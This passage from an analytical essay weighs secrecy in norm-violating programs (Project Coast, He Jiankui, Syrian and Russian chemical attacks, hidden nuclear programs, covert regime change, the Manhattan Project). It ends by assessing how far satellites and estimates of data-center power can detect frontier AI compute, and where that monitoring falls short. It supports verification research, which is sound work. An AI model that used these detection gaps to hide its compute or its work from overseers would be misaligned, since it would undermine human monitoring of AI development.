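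This arrangement gave great power to one army doctor, Wouter Basson, who ran the project. Gould notes the project's documents were consistently vague, probably so that both writer and reader could later deny knowledge. The generals who supervised Basson knew few details, and even successive heads of the armed forces could not convincingly explain to her why the program existed. Jeffrey Bale, who has also studied the program, suggests that an unofficial chain of command may have operated alongside the official one.

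Wynand Swanepoel, a dentist who had served in the military's Special Operations Unit, took over Roodeplaat in 1986. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses him as her example of choosing loyalty over competence, and he told the Commission that he knew nothing about the laboratory's scientific work. Scientists told Gould that they received no clear guidance after he arrived, so they worked on whatever interested them. The microbiologists added the words "has military application" to their proposals to get them approved. One of them was trying to develop a vaccine for sheep.

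Secrecy also made it easier to profit from the program. In 1987 Roodeplaat's managers commissioned plans for a much larger laboratory, but two years later Swanepoel cancelled the expansion for lack of funds. At about the same time he bought shares in Roodeplaat for 50,000 rand, and received 4 million rand for them when the company was privatized in 1991. The journalist Chris Oppermann reported that the ten shareholders received 18 million rand altogether. If the audited total includes that money, nearly a fifth of the laboratory's cost went to the shareholders.

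The barriers between scientists were less effective than the rules suggest. Staff had to lock their offices even to walk down the hallway and could not discuss their work outside their team, but tearoom gossip kept most of them informed. Delta G's production manager was never told what his plant was making, but he could often work it out. Most scientists kept in touch with university colleagues, some of whom jokingly called Delta G "the secretive organisation". Roodeplaat hired international consultants to design the new laboratory, although the plans referred openly to dangerous organisms and nerve agents. Project Coast is therefore stronger evidence that secrecy weakens supervision than that it isolates scientists.

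The weak supervision affected ethics as well as efficiency. Roodeplaat had a committee to review animal experiments, but its chairman, Schalk van Rensburg, could not enter the laboratory where they took place. He was also afraid to resign, because Basson had told him that leaving could put his life in danger.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaty. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, trace the lack of supervision partly to 1973, when the government abolished the post of Defence Secretary, a civilian who had to approve military purchases. They think a clandestine project like this one would have been difficult to launch before then. The chemical company was also a secret front, although no treaty prohibited owning chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The apartheid government had many reasons for secrecy, and it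 was hiding a nuclear weapons program at the same time.

Scholars also dispute whether the program failed. Gould found no military doctrine for using biological weapons, and Gould and Folb found no evidence of large stockpiles. But Hymans argues in Eden and colleagues' roundtable that the program succeeded in its main task, supplying assassination weapons to death squads, and that the government would have organized it differently if it had wanted more. The preface to Gould and Folb's study attributes how much so few people managed to do to secrecy, the lack of civilian control and the complicity of foreigners. This fits Joseph and Poznansky's argument that secrecy can help a small project that an open institution would stop.

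The norm may have kept the program's aims modest, since poisoning one person is easier to deny than spreading disease. But the government mainly feared opponents inside South Africa, and a weapon of mass destruction would have been of little use against them. Members of the security forces also tried at least once to infect a whole community, so the norm did not reliably limit them to individual targets.

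The violators faced few consequences after exposure. Gould argues that the United States knew about the program but pressed South Africa to end it only in 1993, just before the transition to democracy. Police arrested Basson in 1997 for allegedly dealing Ecstasy, and a court acquitted him of all charges in 2002. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why Project Coast still matters* recounts that South Africa's medical council later found him guilty of unethical conduct. But the High Court set those proceedings aside in 2019.

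### A concealed experiment on human embryos

A civilian case shows more clearly how secrecy affects the quality of research. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists thought it was far too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Chinese guidelines had prohibited doing so since 2003.

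The experiment enrolled only eight couples, one of which withdrew, and two pregnancies produced three children. Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had paid for the work with money he raised himself, deliberately evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. He entered the study in China's public register of clinical trials only in November 2018, after the twins were born.

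He therefore avoided the people most likely to notice mistakes. When *MIT Technology Review* published extracts from his unpublished paper in 2019, outside experts found that he had not reproduced the natural mutation he was trying to copy. They also thought the edits might differ between cells in the same child. Some warning signs were visible in the embryos, so an independent reviewer could have told him not to start the pregnancies.

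But an open version of the experiment would probably not have happened at all, let alone been larger or better. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to run a similar experiment. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. The norm probably deterred researchers who would have asked for permission, though one who was willing to lie went ahead anyway.

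Several American scientists knew something about He's plans. Some objected in private, but none exposed him. This supports Hagen's point that many people can learn a secret without anyone making it public.

Exposure harmed He far more than it harmed Basson. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research. He had wanted to be famous as a pioneer and had hired a publicist, but he could claim credit only by admitting what he had done. Similarly, a government that wants to frighten an enemy with a banned weapon has to reveal that it owns one.

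### Threatening and training with a hidden weapon

In April 1990 Saddam Hussein announced that Iraq had advanced chemical weapons and threatened to make fire "eat up half of Israel" if Israel attacked. He made no such announcement about biological weapons, although Iraq was producing them at the time. Syria made a similar open threat in July 2012, when a foreign ministry spokesman said that its chemical weapons were for use only against foreign attackers.

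A hidden weapon can still have some deterrent effect if the enemy suspects it exists. The United States vaccinated about 150,000 troops against anthrax for the Gulf War because it feared an Iraqi biological attack. But suspicion deters much less effectively than an open threat, since the weapon's owner cannot control what the enemy believes or state openly what would provoke its use.

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein had also wanted Iran to think he might still have some. This conflicted with his need to convince inspectors that the weapons were gone. Doubts about whether Iraq had disarmed helped the American and British governments justify the invasion.

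Secrecy also makes training harder. Iraq's army learned to use chemical weapons during five years of war, and by 1988 it used them regularly in its offensives. It had no comparable chance to practise with biological weapons. South Africa could openly train its troops to defend themselves against chemical and biological attack, and according to Gould and Folb it began to do so in 1988. But defensive training does not show commanders when an attack with these weapons would be worth making.

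A lack of doctrine may also mean that generals see little use for a weapon. Iraq's generals had an obvious use for chemical weapons, but Gould could not tell how or where South Africa would have used biological weapons on a large scale. If secrecy rules out uses that need open threats and trained troops, a state can still use a weapon in small, deniable ways, such as killing one dissident, which hardly requires a doctrine or a large exercise.

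### Deniable attacks in Syria

Syria's civil war is the best test of whether a norm pushes violators towards small attacks, because the government used chemical weapons for years while denying it. But its deadliest attack was large. In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the American government put the number at more than 1,400. After the United States threatened to respond with air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

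After that, the government relied mostly on chlorine. Chlorine has many lawful uses, so Syria did not have to surrender it, and finding it at the site of an attack proves less than finding sarin would. Individual chlorine attacks usually killed few people. But researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019 and attributed about 98% of them to the government. About 90% of the attacks came after Ghouta.

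The government did not give up sarin entirely. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, held the government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, and the OPCW appointed its own investigators. By early 2024 they had blamed the Syrian air force or other government forces for five attacks in 2017 and 2018, including one with chlorine in Douma that killed 43 people. Assad's government denied everything until it fell in December 2024.

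Syria's change from sarin to chlorine is consistent with a norm that constrains violators, though stigma was not the only cause, since Syria had given up its declared stockpile under the threat of air strikes. But that threat was a response to the use of a banned weapon, in a war where conventional weapons had already killed far more people without provoking American strikes on the government.

Chlorine was also useful to the government despite its limits. The gas sinks into the basements where people shelter from bombs, and attacks often accompanied sieges and heavy shelling. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within about a day of the attack in April 2018. The government could therefore spread terror through many small attacks without repeating one on the scale of Ghouta. The norm may have reduced the number killed in each attack without preventing the strategy from working.

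### Nerve agents as assassination weapons

Russia's poisonings look like the clearest examples of deniable use. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived. In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and the OPCW later confirmed that he had been exposed to a nerve agent of the same type. He survived, but died in a Russian prison in 2024.

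Official attributions have become more specific over time. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers with the Salisbury attack. In December 2025 a British public inquiry, led by the former judge Lord Hughes, concluded that President Putin must have authorized the operation. In 2021 the American government attributed Navalny's poisoning to the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

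These attacks were small because each had a single main target, so they don't show that a norm prevented something larger. It is harder to explain why the attackers used a nerve agent when a gun would have been less incriminating. They may have hoped that doctors would mistake the poisoning for a natural illness, which is more plausible for Navalny than for Skripal. Gould and Folb found a similar aim in South Africa, where scientists at Roodeplaat wanted poisons that a post-mortem would not detect.

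It is also possible that Russia wanted other dissidents and defectors to guess who was responsible. In that case the stigma made the weapon more attractive, because a forbidden poison is more frightening than a bullet. An official denial would limit the diplomatic damage without hiding the message. This weakens the claim that a hidden weapon cannot threaten anyone, but the threat is crude and aimed at individuals rather than an opposing army.

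More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats in 2018 over the Salisbury attack. Navalny's poisoning came only two years later, so the expulsions evidently did not deter the Russian state from using a nerve agent again, at least inside its own borders.

### Can deniable use wear a norm down?

Small attacks still kill, even if they are better than large ones, and secrecy can spread the danger to people who were never targets. In June 2018 a man in Amesbury, near Salisbury, found a discarded perfume bottle containing Novichok and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died in July. The Hughes inquiry held everyone involved in the attack on Skripal morally responsible for her death.

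Other governments could also learn from repeated attacks that the penalties are bearable. American forces struck a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the United States, Britain and France struck again after Douma in 2018. But most of the chlorine attacks brought no military response. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021, after most of the attacks had ended. If violators care about the consequences of exposure, a record like this should make them less afraid of it.

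Denial slows this process somewhat. Moore and Tumin thought that known violations damage a rule more than hidden ones do, and a government that denies an attack does not argue that such attacks are acceptable. The experiments on denial suggest that it also reduces the pressure to retaliate, especially when the evidence is weak. Denial therefore protects the norm's reputation but leaves the violator freer to attack again. Once investigators have published strong evidence of many attacks, denials hide little, and other governments learn mainly that nobody stopped the attacks.

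The clearest signs that the norm is weakening are attacks with less lethal chemicals. In May 2024 the American government accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian soldiers, and of using riot control agents as a method of warfare, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. Russia denies this too. Many police forces lawfully use tear gas, so a violator can describe a banned use as an ordinary one.

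South Africa took advantage of the same uncertainty. According to Gould and Folb, its security forces replaced the usual tear gas with a more irritating one made for Project Coast, and did not tell the public even when a health professional asked. No government has repeated anything like Iraq's chemical war of the 1980s, which suggests that the norm still restrains large-scale use, but it has been much less effective against weapons that a government can pass off as lawful.

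## Hidden and open efforts compared: nuclear weapons and covert intervention

Each program had its own budget, managers and luck, so we can't use case histories to work out how often secrecy makes a project fail. Political scientists have compiled lists of states that sought nuclear weapons and of American attempts to overthrow foreign governments, and we can use these to compare the success rates of hidden and open efforts. But the comparison suffers from selection bias, because those who hide often face a harder task to begin with.

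### Four ways to seek a nuclear weapon

In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang (2022) identified 29 states that have pursued nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Some changed strategy, so he counted 46 strategies and sorted them into four types.

| Strategy | How it works | Main examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Build a bomb as fast as possible | Soviet Union, France, China | All three succeeded |
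| Sheltered pursuit | Build under the protection of a major power that tolerates it | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three succeeded |
| Hiding | Put secrecy before speed and reveal a finished weapon | Iraq, Taiwan, South Africa, Libya, Syria | One of ten succeeded |
| Hedging | Prepare the means but stop short of a weapon | Japan, Sweden, West Germany | Not an attempt to build one |

In Switzer's review, *Seeking The Bomb* (2024), South Africa is the only one of the ten states that hid their efforts to succeed in building a nuclear weapon. Among all the states that tried, almost half succeeded. If strategy made no difference, a split this uneven between the ten hiders and the six other examples would occur by chance only about once in 1,100 times. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance, but hiding may not have caused it.

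Narang's categories also do not separate secret programs from open ones. Pakistan built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, according to the National Security Archive (2012), but Narang counts Pakistan as sheltered because the United States wanted its help against the Soviets in Afghanistan and chose not to stop the program. The sprinters also kept many secrets. His figures instead compare states that had to hide to avoid being stopped with states that did not have to hide.

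### Who has to hide

Powerful states can sprint for nuclear weapons because nobody can safely stop them, and some weaker states find a protector. The rest have to hide their efforts, and Narang notes that these are probably the states that others least want to have the weapons.

Comparing the success rates of hidden and open efforts could be misleading. Suppose that strong states succeed 90% of the time and weak states 10% of the time, whether or not they hide. If only weak states hide, open efforts will succeed 90% of the time and hidden ones 10%, even though hiding has no effect. The figures would be the same if weak states never succeeded in the open, in which case hiding would help them.

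Narang's theory predicts a state's strategy from its security threats, alliances, domestic politics and vulnerability to attack. He finds that it correctly predicts over 85% of the 46 strategies. If so, it got at most six wrong, which leaves very few cases in which similar states chose different strategies. The better his theory explains which states hide, the harder it is to infer the effect of hiding from his success rates.

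Some of that accuracy may be built into the theory. Switzer complains of circular reasoning, since a fear of hostile neighbours helps to explain why a state wants the bomb and is also the first factor in the theory. He considers the theory a useful guide but not a testable statistical model. Comparing the same state before and after one of the 17 changes of strategy might be fairer, but it would not remove the problem, because states tend to change strategy when their circumstances change.

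A further difficulty is that these states hid mainly to avoid sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared an Iraqi bomb, and it would have feared one even if no norm had existed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, may have made sanctions and attacks easier to justify. But South Africa, the one state that hid successfully, was not violating the treaty when it built its weapons, because it joined only in 1991, after dismantling them.

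### How the hidden programs ended

With North Korean help, Syria built a nuclear reactor inside a plain building near the Euphrates. American and Israeli satellites had photographed the building for years, but analysts were not very concerned because nobody was defending it. In March 2007 Israeli intelligence copied the contents of a laptop belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy agency. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor that September, probably weeks before workers would have loaded the fuel.

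In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang describes Syria's effort as "within weeks of the finish line". This overstates its progress, since Syria would still have needed to produce plutonium and make a weapon. Secrecy evidently did not prevent Syria from building a reactor, but it made the reactor harder to protect, because air defences would have drawn attention to it.

In 1988, a senior nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with information about Taiwan's nuclear program. American officials then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. One defection was enough to end the program because Taiwan depended on American protection.

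Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work after the Israeli attack. International inspectors discovered how large it was only in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If Saddam Hussein had waited a few years before invading, Iraq might have been a second case in which hiding succeeded.

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003, after negotiations with the United States and Britain and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts. The program had achieved little by then. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, says Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions held it back. Exposure may therefore have ended a program that would have failed anyway.

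South Africa did not fully hide its nuclear program. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, and foreign pressure led the government to abandon a planned test. It still built six bombs, later dismantled them, and admitted to them only in 1993. If it had kept quiet, Narang's list might contain no successful hider. The list may also omit hidden programs that failed without anyone noticing.

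Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He counts nine states known or suspected to have worked in secret after joining the NPT, and he says all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. But he must be leaving out North Korea, which joined in 1985, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

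Most of these failures came from discovery followed by bombing, war or diplomatic pressure. They are good evidence that a violator has reason to fear exposure, but much weaker evidence that hiding made the work itself slower or worse. Showing that would require comparing how much time and money similar programs needed. Libya is the clearest case of a badly run program, but its government ran many things badly, so secrecy may not have been the cause.

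### When the visible footprint shrinks

Hidden nuclear programs may also be getting harder to catch. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could now build basic gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Small centrifuge plants are also very difficult to detect.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from the article that shows how much smaller enrichment plants have become. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little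 as $20 million.

Kemp draws on the history of about 20 national programs, 13 of which, by Jenkins's account, received no outside help. He also uses secret government studies. According to the National Security Archive, a 1960 report by Union Carbide, a contractor for the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that building a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult". A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people then built a working set of centrifuges within 15 months.

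But as the company learned more, it raised its estimate of how long a highly industrial country would need to produce weapons material, from about five years in 1960 to eight in 1964, or five if the country had some knowledge of American work. In its 1960 report, the company also expected the least industrial countries to need a more advanced partner and to have trouble keeping a plant completely secret. Asking for help gives outsiders another way to discover the effort.

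Most countries in Kemp's history also weren't hiding a weapons program. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges and never built a bomb. Their experience shows that a competent team can manage the technology in ordinary conditions. A covert team might find it harder to recruit good engineers or get advice when the machines break. Kemp says that running a research program is still difficult, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secrecy makes this kind of difficulty worse.

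Still, a smaller project helps a violator because satellites can detect less of it and fewer people know the secret. At the illustrative leak rate of 1 in 100,000 per person per year, a plant with 12,000 staff has a 70% chance of a leak within ten years, while a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance. A small team also loses much less by working in secret, because its members can all know each other and share what they learn.

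When a nuclear program is hidden, investigators have to rely on spies, defectors and scattered traces. Iran's centrifuge program remained largely secret until 2002. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) could not establish whether a suspected North Korean site was an enrichment plant. An MIT News article on North Korea describes how researchers look for many small technical developments that mean nothing individually but together suggest a new capability.

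Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model nuclear proliferation as a race between concealment and detection. They assume starting values of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment, reflecting a consensus that detectors are now well ahead. In the model, tools such as AI and 3D printing improve concealment smoothly, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. They warn that detection may eventually stop being enough, but they present the model as a way of organizing the problem, not a forecast.

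They also point out that assembling a weapon is harder to observe than producing the fissile material for it, so monitoring has concentrated on the material. If production also becomes easy to hide, the NPT will have much less power to constrain a state that has decided to cheat, though it could still deter a state from deciding to.

Kemp's solution is to change what states want. In the MIT News interview he proposes, among other things, a stronger norm that would lead people to vilify a leader for seeking nuclear weapons. He cites chemical weapons as a precedent, claiming that the international community universally shunned the dictators who built them and that their regimes collapsed. This claim was too optimistic when he made it in 2014, because Assad was still in power and the Security Council had never imposed sanctions on Iraq for its chemical attacks on Iran.

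### Covert and open regime change

Governments also hide when they break the rule against overthrowing each other. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used archival research to list American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. Earlier studies had looked only at open operations, so they missed most cases. The Modern War Institute cites a count of 64 covert operations and six open ones between 1947 and 1989.

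Covert operations included support for coups, interference in elections and aid to dissidents, and an operation counted as successful if it replaced the target's leadership. According to War on the Rocks, 25 of the 64 covert attempts (39%) succeeded. Most of the 64 did not stay secret, so O'Rourke's category covers operations that Washington intended to keep secret, including those that were exposed.

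Six overt operations are too few for a useful comparison. Even if overt operations were no more likely to succeed than covert ones, at least four of the six (67%) would succeed by chance about one time in five. The methods also differ. Landing an army would probably work more often than funding a political party, even if neither were secret.

Selection works differently in covert intervention than in the nuclear cases. A superpower can usually act openly, and chooses covert action because it is less burdensome. The National Interest's *The Dangers of Romanticizing Regime Change* quotes O'Rourke's view that deniability reduces a mission's military and economic burden and the damage to the intervening state's reputation.

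Leaders may therefore sensibly accept worse odds for a covert operation. Suppose that success is worth 10, an invasion requires sacrifices worth 6 and succeeds 80% of the time, and a covert operation requires sacrifices worth 1 and succeeds 39% of the time. On balance, the invasion is worth 2 on average and the covert operation 2.9. A low success rate could then mean that leaders try covert action even when it is unlikely to work because it requires little sacrifice, rather than that secrecy makes it less likely to work.

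Michael Poznansky, who wrote *Secret Innovation* with Joseph, gives the norm a larger role. In his 2020 book *In the Shadow of International Law*, he argues that leaders became more reluctant to overthrow governments openly after states wrote the rule of non-intervention into international law in the 1940s. Leaders may act openly if they can claim self-defence or authorization from an international body, but without such an excuse they are more likely to act covertly, because an open violation would make their country look hypocritical and damage its credibility.

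This argument fits the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, which Washington conducted openly while citing a request from neighbouring states. But good legal excuses may be easier to find when an intervention is popular or militarily easy, so having an excuse doesn't prove that the law determined the choice. Poznansky's argument is still useful because it explains why a government with overwhelming force might choose a weaker method.

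### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy changed the plan several times so that he could more believably deny American involvement.

The CIA first proposed a daytime landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where the exiles could retreat and fight as guerrillas. Kennedy thought this looked too much like an American invasion and asked for something quieter. The planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, where swamps cut the exiles off from the mountains. The new site had an airstrip, so the United States could claim that the exiles' bombers were flying from Cuban soil.

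The need for deniability also limited the air attacks. The exiles had to fly old bombers of a type that Castro's air force also used, and the first raid, on 15 April, used eight instead of the 16 the planners had wanted. Another exile pilot flew to Miami and claimed to be a Cuban defector. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, repeated this story without knowing it was false, and reporters soon noticed problems with it.

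Kennedy then cancelled a second raid planned for dawn on 17 April, when the exiles were landing. Castro's surviving planes sank two of the exiles' supply ships that day. The exiles ran short of ammunition and surrendered within three days. More than 100 died, and Castro's forces captured about 1,200.

Secrecy within the American government also did damage. The planners did not consult the CIA's own intelligence analysts, who could have questioned the hope that the landing would set off an uprising. Yet American newspapers had reported on the exiles' training before the invasion, so secrecy restricted the operation without making it very deniable.

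The exiles would probably have lost even if the cancelled raid had gone ahead. Castro had tens of thousands of soldiers and a much larger militia. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, later criticized the agency's planning and suggested that the invasion might have been doomed from the start. More bombing might have saved the ships and prolonged the fighting, but only American troops were likely to bring down the government.

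Kennedy had publicly ruled out using American troops a few days before the landing. He was worried about opinion in Latin America and at the UN, as Poznansky's argument would lead us to expect, but he also feared that the Soviet Union would respond by moving against West Berlin. We cannot say exactly how much each motive contributed to the loss of air support. The case still shows how a wish for deniability can weaken an operation one decision at a time, even when the violator has far more military power than its target.

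### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the strongest counterexample to the claim that secrecy cripples a large program. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost around $2 billion. The Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project was organized more like a covert program than a classified one, because most workers did not know what they were making and the government hid the project's existence from the public and most of Congress.

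The Manhattan Project did not keep its secrets very well. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* summarizes the project's official security history, which records over 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several clergymen in the South mentioned the energy in uranium-235 in their sermons, and investigators traced the references to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

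If an average of 100,000 people worked on the project for two years, the 1,500 cases amount to roughly one per 130 people per year, about 30 times Grimes's highest leak rate. Yet none of them stopped the project. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources, but Moscow used the information for its own program and had no reason to publish it. Hagen distinguishes a leak from an effective exposure, and neither the 1,500 cases nor the spying amounted to an effective exposure.

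The Manhattan Project could also have survived publicity. A newspaper story would have alerted Germany and Japan and perhaps caused trouble in Congress, but the United States would hardly have abandoned the work during a world war. No treaty forbade an atomic bomb, and no foreign government could have imposed sanctions on the United States for building one. Publicity would be much more dangerous for a norm violator with as many staff and leaks.

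The war also gave the project priority access to money, materials and industrial companies. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to use as electrical conductors. Companies such as Du Pont and Union Carbide contributed engineers, and Britain sent some of its best physicists. A covert program backed by a rich government might obtain similar funds, as the Soviet biological program did, but it could not ask companies and foreign allies for help as freely.

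Many leading scientists, some of them refugees from fascism, wanted to join the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to the official history, security depended less on the threat of punishment than on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. A program that breaks a strong norm has to overcome reluctance, as with the Soviet recruits who privately objected to biological weapons. It can still appeal to patriotism, especially if it persuades its scientists that an enemy is doing the same work.

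The need for secrecy also ended when the bomb was ready. The United States used it in August 1945, announced it, and published an official account of the project within days. The project's managers had to keep the secret for only about three years, and they never had to design a weapon that the government could deny owning.

Compartmentation, which limited people to the information their own jobs required, caused trouble, and the Manhattan Project relaxed it where scientists most needed to cooperate. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, wanted strict barriers everywhere. But Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, insisted that its scientists be able to discuss the whole problem. The laboratory held a regular colloquium for its scientific staff, although Groves disliked it. To protect the secret, the Army isolated the site,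 censored the mail and restricted contact with the project's other laboratories.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described what this openness could achieve. At Los Alamos, he supervised young technicians who were doing calculations without knowing their purpose. He got permission to tell them, and they began to work at night and invent better methods. By his account, they had solved three problems in the previous nine months and then solved nine in three months, nine times the rate. This is one man's recollection, and the group also reorganized its work, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the end of secrecy. But the comparison is unusually good because the same people were doing the same kind of task.

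Feynman also told of a visit to Oak Ridge, where workers were storing uranium in potentially dangerous ways because nobody had explained the risk to them. The Army let him explain it after Los Alamos warned that it could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety. A norm violator could make exceptions to secrecy like these, as the Soviet program did when it sent weapons scientists to train the virologists at Vector. But every exception adds someone who understands the work and could expose it, and a violator has more to lose from exposure than the Army did.

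## What frontier AI development needs and how much of it can be seen

A small project is harder to detect than a large one, as Kemp argues about centrifuge plants. Work on frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, happens at both scales. Companies train their largest models in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, but researchers can test many new ideas on a handful of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the main drivers of progress. Compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI systems, is by far the easiest of the three for outsiders to see.

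### The largest data centers

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It gives their compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), whereas the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. At Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion, more than the Manhattan Project cost when adjusted for inflation.

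According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute has doubled every seven months.

China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one in Inner Mongolia with about 5% of Colossus 2's compute. The table compares it with the five most powerful sites in the world.

| Data center | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
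|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

Even a good estimate of a site's power gives only a rough idea of its compute, as the last column shows. Abilene uses less power than New Carlisle but has more compute, because it has different chips. An analyst who knew only how much power a site could draw might be wrong about its compute by a factor of two or more.

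Power estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That ranking, from early November, still put Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. The newer figure is about a third higher, which is within the margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from new equipment.

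### What satellites show

Modern AI chips give off so much heat that most large data centers have rows of cooling equipment outside the building or on the roof. They also have backup generators and an electrical substation, and together these features distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside. For a Google building in Omaha, the estimated cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. For a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, analysts got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another.

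Repeated images can also show how a site develops. At Horinger, Epoch's analysts followed construction from land clearing in October 2023 to the opening of the first building in June 2025. Two more buildings were running by August 2026. Satellites would photograph almost any building of this size many times while it was going up.

Images can also show that a company's claims are false. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. A photograph from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. It began removing the extra turbines after residents complained,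 and an image from October 2025 shows 12. This is a small example of exposure bringing a rule-breaker into line, but the company was operating openly under local law and had a local business to protect.

But analysts usually need to know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images a poor way to find data centers from scratch. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then uses images to measure them. For example, it learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times* and recognized the buildings because they resembled one in Indiana. Work at Horinger began with an official ceremony.

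Even with this publicity, Epoch estimates that its database covers only 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Much of the rest is probably not secret. Epoch has concentrated on the United States and on large, recent sites, and many data centers under 100 MW are little known even though no one is trying to hide them. But most of the 45% is at sites that their owners were happy to publicize, so it is weak evidence of how many hidden sites the same methods would find.

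Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are doing or who is using them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If analysts cannot establish who uses a large commercial data center they have already found and measured, they are unlikely to learn from satellite images whether the work inside breaks a rule.

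### Why chips are easier to trace than buildings

Epoch knows that its database of data centers is incomplete because it also estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, and it can check the database against that total. Nobody has a similar total for the number of data centers.

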